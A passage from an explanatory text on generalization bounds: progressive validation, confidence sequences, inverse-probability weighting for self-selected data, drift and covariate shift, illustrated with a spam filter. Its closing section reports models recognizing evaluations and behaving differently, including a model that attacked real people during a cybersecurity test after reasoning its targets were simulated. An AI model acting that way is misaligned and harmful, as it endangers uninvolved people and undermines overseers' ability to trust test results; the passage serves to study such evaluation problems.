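A tighter bound follows from fixing a number λ > 0 before the tests begin. Given the past, exp(−λLᵢ) averages 1 − c·R(hᵢ), where c = 1 − e^(−λ). Dividing each exp(−λLᵢ) by its average gives factors whose product averages 1, and Markov's inequality limits how large that product is likely to be. Since −ln(1 − cx) is a convex function of x, we can then replace the separate risks by their average. With K mistakes in m tests and probability at least 1 − δ,

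average of R(hᵢ) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −(λK + ln(1/δ))/m ) ) / ( 1 − e^(−λ) )

A team that expects an error rate of about 5% can choose λ = 0.25, but it must do so before counting the mistakes. For 100 mistakes in 2,000 emails, the bound is 6.3%, compared with 5.9% for a single classifier tested on an ordinary held-out set. With 10 mistakes, the same λ gives 1.2%, compared with 0.85%.

### Choosing one model

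As with the k models in cross-validation, the team can pick one classifier from the sequence at random for each new email, or average all their predictions if the loss is convex. The bound on the average risk applies to either method.

Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, showed how to select a single model for any bounded loss. At least one model in the sequence must have a risk no higher than the average, and each model has a test set of its own, namely the examples that arrived after it. For a model with r examples still to come out of n, they add a penalty to its average loss on those r examples:

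√( ln( n(n + 1)/δ ) / (2r) )

The team then keeps the model with the lowest total. Suppose it starts the procedure at the first of its 10,000 emails. A classifier trained on 8,000 of them has 2,000 left for testing and a penalty of 7.3 points. One trained on 9,900 has only 100 left and a penalty of 33 points, so the method usually doesn't choose the latest models. Each total is also an upper bound on that model's risk. If the classifier trained on 8,000 emails has an error of 5% on the rest, its total is 12.3%. If that classifier had been the only candidate, Hoeffding's bound would be 7.7%.

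They proved that, with 95% confidence, the selected model's risk is at most the average progressive loss plus 22 percentage points for 10,000 examples. The penalty has to account for 10,000 candidates, so the team can reduce it by saving fewer classifiers. With five saved classifiers, the risk of the one trained on 8,000 emails is at most 8.4% by the union bound.

### A bound on excess risk

The progressive test also leads to a bound on excess risk over g, the best model in the class. Zhang (2019), in *Online to batch conversion*, gives the argument in lecture notes. It combines two inequalities, each of which fails with probability at most δ/2:

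1. By the martingale proof, the average risk of the models is at most their average progressive loss plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).
2. As in the earlier bound from the training error, R(g) is at least M − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where M is the lowest average loss that any fixed model in the class achieves on the same n examples.

Subtracting gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of R(hᵢ) − R(g) ≤ [average progressive loss − M] + 2·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

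The bracket multiplied by n is the regret, the number of extra mistakes the learner made compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. Suppose the learner starts from nothing and makes 600 mistakes on the 10,000 emails, while the best fixed model makes 300. The regret is 300 mistakes, which contributes 3 percentage points to the bound. The deviation terms add 2.7 points, so the average excess risk is at most 5.7 points. Zhang's version has cruder constants and would give 5.9 points for these terms.

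Much of this excess comes from the early models, which have seen few emails. If the team instead trains on 8,000 emails first and makes 100 mistakes in a progressive test on the other 2,000, the formula with λ = 0.25 gives an upper bound of 6.4% on the average risk at 97.5% confidence. Subtracting the earlier lower bound of 2.64% on R(g) gives an excess risk of at most 3.8 points. This bound is 0.4 points higher than the 3.4 points for the held-out classifier, but the progressive test lets the team train on more emails.

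For some learners, theory limits the regret in advance, and the team does not have to find M. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves such a limit for online subgradient descent, which moves the weights a small step η against the slope of each loss. Let w be the current weights, w′ the weights after the step and u the weights of any fixed model. If the loss is convex and its slope is at most 1, then

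2η·(loss of w − loss of u) ≤ ‖w − u‖² − ‖w′ − u‖² + η²

When we add this up over all the emails, the distances cancel except for the first and last. The regret is therefore at most ‖w₁ − u‖²/(2η) + ηn/2, where w₁ is the starting point. If the learner starts with zero weights and every allowed u has length at most 1, then for n = 10,000 and η = 0.01 the limit is 50 + 50 = 100, or 1 point per email. For a loss between 0 and 1, the model with the averaged weights then has an excess risk of at most 3.7 points at 95% confidence, however many features there are. The regret limit holds for every sequence of emails, and only the deviation terms require the emails to be i.i.d.

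Averaging over the whole sequence can add a logarithmic factor. If the risk after t examples is about d/t, the average over all n models is about d·ln(n)/n, although the last model's risk is only d/n. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) has a factor of this kind in its excess-risk bound and cites a proof that it is suboptimal. Leaving out the early models can remove the factor. In this example, the average over the last three quarters of the sequence is about 1.8·d/n.

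*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) proves this for problems in which some model in the class makes no mistakes. The proof requires a learner that ignores the order of its examples and makes few leave-one-out mistakes. If it makes at most 21 such mistakes, the average risk over the last three quarters of 10,000 examples is at most 1.2% at 95% confidence. The uniform bound for a filter with 20 features (VC dimension 21) was 4.9% when training error was zero.

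### Stopping when the bound looks good

A bound that assumes a fixed number of tests is invalid if a team tests emails one at a time and stops as soon as the bound is low enough. Suppose the team tests the coin-toss classifier, computes the exact 95% bound after every test, and stops once it falls below 50%, at which point the bound is false. This can happen after five tests with no mistakes, eight with one, 11 with two, and so on. Each of these results has a probability below 5%, but the chance that at least one of them occurs within 20 tests is 9.9%. With unlimited tests, the team is certain to get a false bound eventually.

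A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each number of tests, that are all true at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The martingale proof needs only one change to produce one. After t tests, consider

exp( λ(D₁ + … + D_t) − λ²t/8 )

This quantity starts at 1 and, by step 1 of the proof, never rises on average from one email to the next. Markov's inequality limits the chance that it is 1/δ or more at one chosen time to δ. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ. This works because, as when the player in the betting game stops early, the average at the stopping time is still at most 1.

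The team has to fix λ in advance, so it picks the best value for some planned number of tests t₀. The margin after t tests is then

½ · (1 + t₀/t) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2t₀) )

At t = t₀, this margin equals Hoeffding's for a fixed number of tests, so the extra protection doesn't widen the margin there. At any other t, it is ½(√(t/t₀) + √(t₀/t)) times as wide as Hoeffding's. The table gives margins at 95% confidence for t₀ = 2,000. The last column uses a plain union bound, which allows a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) at test t.

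| Tests | Fixed number of tests | Confidence sequence | Union bound over all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 28.7 points | 24.7 points |
| 500 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points | 12.4 points |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |

The margin of this confidence sequence never falls below 1.4 points, however many emails the team tests. Averaging the exponential over many values of λ removes this lower limit. With suitable normal weights, the two-sided margin after 2,000 tests is 3.4 points, slightly wider than the 3.0 for a fixed number of tests. The sharper formula with λ = 0.25 also holds simultaneously at all times, for the same reason.

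If the classifier never changes, all the upper bounds apply to the same risk, so the team may report the lowest one so far. In progressive validation, each bound applies to the average risk up to that point, so the team has to report the current one.

PAC-Bayes bounds also have time-uniform versions, which let the team update its posterior after every example and stop at any time. The prior must still be fixed in advance. Most published versions rely on Ville's inequality, according to *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024), which shows that a union bound over sample sizes can make any PAC-Bayes bound time-uniform. This loosens the bound only slightly if the bound depends on 1/δ only through its logarithm. For the linear classifier with a KL divergence of 50 and an average training error of 3% on 10,000 emails, giving sample size n the share δ/(n(n + 1)) raises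 the bound from 5.2% to 5.6%. If part of a bound is proportional to 1/δ itself, the same change multiplies that part by about 100 million.

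## Data the learner selects and distributions that change

In a progressive test, each classifier may depend on everything that came before it, as long as the next email is a fresh draw from the distribution the team cares about. This condition fails when the learner chooses which emails get labels or when the distribution of incoming emails changes.

### A filter that stops asking

Suppose 90% of incoming emails are ordinary messages and 10% are newsletters, and 30% of the newsletters are spam. The filter learns an email's label only if it delivers the email and the user responds. It delivers newsletters unless more than half of those labelled so far were spam. If the first labelled newsletter is spam, the filter blocks all later ones and never receives the labels that would correct it.

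From then on, the filter is wrong about 70% of newsletters. If it errs on 2% of ordinary emails, its risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 70% = 8.8%. But all its new labels come from ordinary emails. On 2,000 of them it makes about 40 mistakes, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 2.6%, and more labels only bring that bound closer to 2%. The martingale proof fails at its first step because, given the past, the expected loss on the next labelled email is 2% instead of 8.8%.

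In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. Two other common methods also select their own data. In active learning, the learner asks people to label the examples it is least sure about, so its measured error is usually too high. In self-training, the model labels new examples itself and then trains on them, so its agreement with those labels is no evidence that they are right. In these settings the sample itself is biased, whereas when a team reuses a held-out set, the sample is still fair and the choice of model causes the bias.

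### Inverse-probability weights

The team can repair the estimate by making the selection random. For each incoming email i, the learner looks at the email and the past data, sets a probability πᵢ above zero, and obtains the label with that probability. Let Qᵢ be 1 if it obtains the label and 0 if not. The team then replaces the loss Lᵢ with the weighted loss Qᵢ·Lᵢ/πᵢ, which has the right conditional mean:

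1. Fix the past and the email, including its hidden label. Then Lᵢ and πᵢ are fixed numbers and only Qᵢ is random. The weighted loss averages πᵢ·Lᵢ/πᵢ = Lᵢ.
2. Now average over the incoming email. It is a fresh draw given the past, so Lᵢ averages R(hᵢ).

The difference between R(hᵢ) and the weighted loss therefore has mean zero given the past, and the martingale argument works again.

Suppose the filter delivers a random 5% of the newsletters it would otherwise block. Of 2,000 incoming emails, about 1,800 are ordinary, and the filter makes 36 mistakes on them. About ten of the 200 newsletters are delivered and labeled, and the filter is wrong on seven of those. Each of the seven mistakes counts 20 times because about one in 20 newsletters is delivered, so the estimated error rate is (36 + 140)/2,000 = 8.8%, which matches the true rate.

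Weighting the losses widens the margin, because a weighted loss can be as large as 1/π. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Freedman's inequality gives a smaller margin because it uses the variance of the weighted loss, which is at most the average of 1/π over incoming emails. The table gives both margins for an upper bound on the risk at 95% confidence, with 2,000 incoming emails and a known 10% share of newsletters.

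| Chance of labelling a newsletter | Newsletters labelled | Hoeffding margin | Freedman margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 40 | 13.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 5% | about 10 | 54.7 points | 9.4 points |
| 1% | about 2 | vacuous | 18.1 points |

With a 5% chance, the upper bound is 18.2%. If the team had labelled all 2,000 emails and counted 176 mistakes, the exact bound would be 9.9%.

Random selection can also reduce the number of labels needed if it favours examples the classifier is more likely to get wrong. Suppose the team has 20,000 unlabelled emails. Its classifier errs on 1% of the 18,000 it is sure about and on 41% of the other 2,000, or 5% overall. If the team labels a random 6% of the first group and 46% of the second, it uses about 2,000 labels, and the weighted estimate of the error rate has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. With 2,000 labels chosen evenly at random,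 the standard error would be 0.49 points, and reducing it to 0.34 would take about twice as many labels.

The learner has to record each selection probability πᵢ when it makes the choice, and πᵢ must not depend on the hidden label. A learner that only requests a label for the most uncertain email gives the rest a probability of zero, which no weight can correct. Weights don't correct self-training either, because the learner uses its own predictions as labels, and these may be wrong.

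### Excess risk from bandit data

The same weights can be used in training. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) bounds the excess risk of the model with the lowest weighted training error, compared with the best model in the class. Risk is measured under a fixed way of choosing actions, such as giving each action equal importance.

Bibaut and colleagues assume that the situations and the outcomes of each action follow a fixed distribution, that losses are bounded, that the class is not too rich, and that the weight in round t never exceeds a known limit γₜ. The main term of their bound after T rounds is then proportional to √(γ/T), where γ is the average of these limits. If the learner explores at random with probability t^(−β) in round t, the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as T^(−(1−β)/2). For β = 1/3, halving this bound takes eight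 times as much data, compared with four times for i.i.d. data. An earlier analysis of a related method guaranteed only a rate of T^(−(1/2−β)), so halving that bound would take 64 times as much data. The newer rate is faster because the proof averages out the weight, as in step 1 above, before bounding anything by its largest value. They also prove faster rates for squared loss and a convex class. The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so the team cannot compute a certificate from them.

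Bibaut and colleagues tested the weights on 51 classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems with 100,000 rounds and β = 1/3. By the last round, the learner explored only about 2% of the time. They then fitted models to the collected data with seven weighting schemes and measured the squared error on 1,000 new rounds with random actions. For linear models, inverse-probability weights clearly beat unweighted training and the other schemes. For decision trees, all the schemes did about equally well. They attribute this difference to the linear models' poor fit, since the weights determine which cases a model fits best when it cannot fit them all.

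### Bounds without selection probabilities

Many learners do not select data at random, so they have no probabilities to record. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, instead limit how far the learner can move its own training sample. They measure this by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move the examples to turn one dataset into another. The argument has three steps:

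1. The initial sample is i.i.d., so with high probability it lies within a known distance of the true distribution.
2. Each change that the learner makes to the sample is at most L times as large as the previous change. After T rounds, the total is at most the first change times 1 + L + … + L^(T−1).
3. If moving an example by one unit never changes its loss by more than a fixed amount, these distances also limit the gap between the model's risk and its training error.

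The team can check the conditions in steps 2 and 3 by analysing its algorithm and its loss, without having to trust the new labels. Since only the initial sample is random, the bound holds for every T at once, so the team can stop at any time.

In one example, a model predicts pipeline failures from age and pressure. It starts with 10,000 labelled pipelines and labels one more itself in each round. After 100 rounds, its risk exceeds its training error by at most 0.179 at 95% confidence. It has to stop labelling before round 240 to keep this bound below 0.2.

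This bound is loose, since the loss in the example can only lie between 0.37 and 1.17. The initial sample accounts for 0.163 of the 0.179, and self-labelling for 0.015. A simpler argument gives a total of about 0.034. Self-labelling keeps the model in the same class, so a uniform bound over that class, based on the original 10,000 pipelines, still covers it. With Rademacher complexity, the margin is about 0.026. The 100 extra examples can change the training error by at most 0.8 × 100/10,100, or 0.008. Under this simpler bound, a limit of 0.2 would allow about 2,800 self-labelled pipelines instead of 239. The Wasserstein term also shrinks much more slowly with sample size as the number of features grows. With 20 features and a label, it shrinks like n^(−1/21), so halving it takes about two million times as much data.

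Rodemann and Bailie present their results as a baseline for cases where stronger assumptions are unavailable. The results cover many methods, including ones that replace examples. They also bound the excess risk over the best model in the class. One version of this bound requires a strongly convex loss, which rises at least as steeply as a parabola around its minimum, so it excludes multilayer neural networks. Another version drops this condition and the limit on how the sample changes. It instead uses the difference between the current model's average loss on the original sample and the lowest average loss that any model in the class achieves there. This difference can fall again if later rounds undo earlier damage, whereas the worst-case term can only grow.

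### A best model that moves

Spammers change their methods, so the best filter this month may not be the best one next month. In *Adaptive Sequential Machine Learning*, Wilson, Bu and Veeravalli (2019) ask how many new examples a learner needs at each time step to keep its excess risk below a target ε, where excess risk is measured against the best model in the class at that step. They assume that the best model's weights move by at most ρ per step and that the risk is strongly convex with constant m.

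At step n, the learner draws Kₙ new examples and continues training from its previous weights. Strong convexity implies that a model with an excess risk of εₙ₋₁ is at most √(2εₙ₋₁/m) away from the best weights. The best weights then move by up to ρ. If b(d, K) bounds the expected excess risk after training on K examples from a starting distance d, then

εₙ = b( √(2εₙ₋₁/m) + ρ, Kₙ )

The learner picks the smallest K for which b(√(2ε/m) + ρ, K) is at most ε. For stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model once per example, b(d, K) is roughly 1/K + d²/K², where d is the starting distance. With all constants set to 1, a target of ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the starting distance is at most 1.45 and the learner needs 12 examples per step. With only a bound of 10 on the starting distance, it would need 38. The rule can be wasteful when little changes. With ρ = 0, it still requires 11 examples per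 step, although the old model already meets the target.

In practice, ρ is unknown. A strongly convex risk has a slope of at least m times the distance to its minimum, so a model's slope limits how far it is from the best weights. Wilson and colleagues therefore estimate each move of the best model by

‖wₙ − wₙ₋₁‖ + (slope at wₙ)/m + (slope at wₙ₋₁)/m

where wₙ are the weights found at step n and each slope is the length of the average gradient over that step's examples. They average these estimates over time. Taking the maximum would be safer at first, but one noisy step could raise it permanently. Because the examples used to measure the slope also trained the model, the slope tends to be too small, just as training error is, so they add a correction. In an earlier version of the work, Wilson and Veeravalli (2018), in *Adaptive Sequential Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning*,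 also estimated the move from how much two successive samples differ. This estimate is generally tighter when the models fit poorly, but it needs a constraint for every pair of examples. Two samples of 2,000 emails would require about eight million.

The theorem guarantees that the estimate of ρ will eventually be high enough, but it does not give the number of steps this takes. The resulting guarantee is also only on expected excess risk, so it is weaker than a 95% bound for the filter in use today.

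Wilson and colleagues first tried the rule on an artificial regression problem with ρ = 1 and a target of 0.1. The excess risk averaged 0.028 over 20 runs, which met the target but suggests that the rule used more examples than necessary. They also tested it on an artificial classification task whose two classes moved slowly around a sphere, and on predicting incomes from a US household survey that ran from 1974 to 2012. In both, the rule gave a much lower test loss than taking the same total number of examples at the first step. That is a weak baseline when the problem keeps changing. Taking an equal number of examples at each step would have been a stronger one, especially as the rule's own sample sizes soon settled down. It is also impossible to check whether the rule met its target on the survey data, because the best model for each year is unknown.

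### Deployment emails that differ from the test

A filter may also meet a different mix of emails in use than in its test. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The team can then weight each test loss by

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in the test)

When we average over test inputs, the test probability cancels and leaves the average over deployment inputs, which is the deployment risk.

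Suppose the 2,000 held-out emails consist of 1,600 ordinary messages with 40 mistakes and 400 newsletters with 60 mistakes, and the new users receive equal numbers of both. Dividing each group's new share by its old share gives weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for ordinary messages and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for newsletters, which raises the estimated risk from 5% to 8.75%. Exact upper bounds for the two groups, each at 97.5% confidence, combine to an upper bound of about 11% on the overall risk. The weighted sample is about as informative as 1,280 emails from the new mix.

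Reweighting the test losses only works if every kind of email in deployment also had a chance of appearing in the test. If the new users receive mail in a language that the test could not have included, that mail has infinite weight and the test losses contain no information about it.

The weights are easy to estimate from unlabelled emails when there are only two groups, but estimating them can be impossible with rich inputs. In the example with a billion kinds of email, suppose the team has 10,000 labelled test emails and 10,000 unlabelled deployment emails. In one world, both samples come from all billion kinds, so every weight is 1 and a classifier with a 5% risk in the test has the same risk in deployment. In another, the test emails come from a random half of the kinds, where the classifier's risk is still 5%, and the deployment emails come from the other half, where it is always wrong.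 In about four cases out of five, no kind appears twice in either world, and the team can't tell from the data which world it is in. In those cases, a 95% upper bound on the deployment risk that is valid in the second world must almost always be 100%, even if the team is in the first.

Unlabelled data help even less if the labels may change. For example, users may start to report newsletters that they used to welcome. The emails look the same before and after, but the filter's risk can be anything from 0% to 100%. Unlabelled emails can show that the inputs have changed, but any upper bound on the risk below 100% requires new labels or an assumption about how the labels can change.

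New labels are often the better choice. If the filter makes ten mistakes on 200 randomly chosen deployment emails, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is 8.3%. This bound requires no weights and no assumption about the shift. Alternatively, the team could assume, without measuring it, that at least 98% of the new mail follows the old distribution, and allow for a mistake on every other email. The original bound of 5.9% then becomes 0.98 × 5.9% + 2% = 7.8%.

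### Models that recognize tests

A language model can itself react to the difference between test and deployment, so a test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this testing indicates that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

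If a model behaves differently on inputs it classifies as likely tests, its losses in testing and deployment may not come from the same distribution, because signs of a test are common in evaluations and rare in use. A larger test does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves on such inputs. Suppose a model passes the 2,995 tests needed to certify a failure rate below one in 1,000, but classifies 90% of them as likely tests. It then treats only about 300 as ordinary use, and 300 tests without a failure can only certify a failure rate below 1%. That bound also assumes that these 300 cases are typical of ordinary use.

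A model's ability to recognize a test does not invalidate the bound if the model behaves the same way regardless. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance and argues that the AI developer Anthropic has published too little about it. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

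A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better, which would make the measured risk too low, or worse, which would make it too high. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

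Testers could measure part of the effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without signs of a test, in random order, and comparing the failure rates in pairs. The result would cover only the signs the testers know about and can remove.
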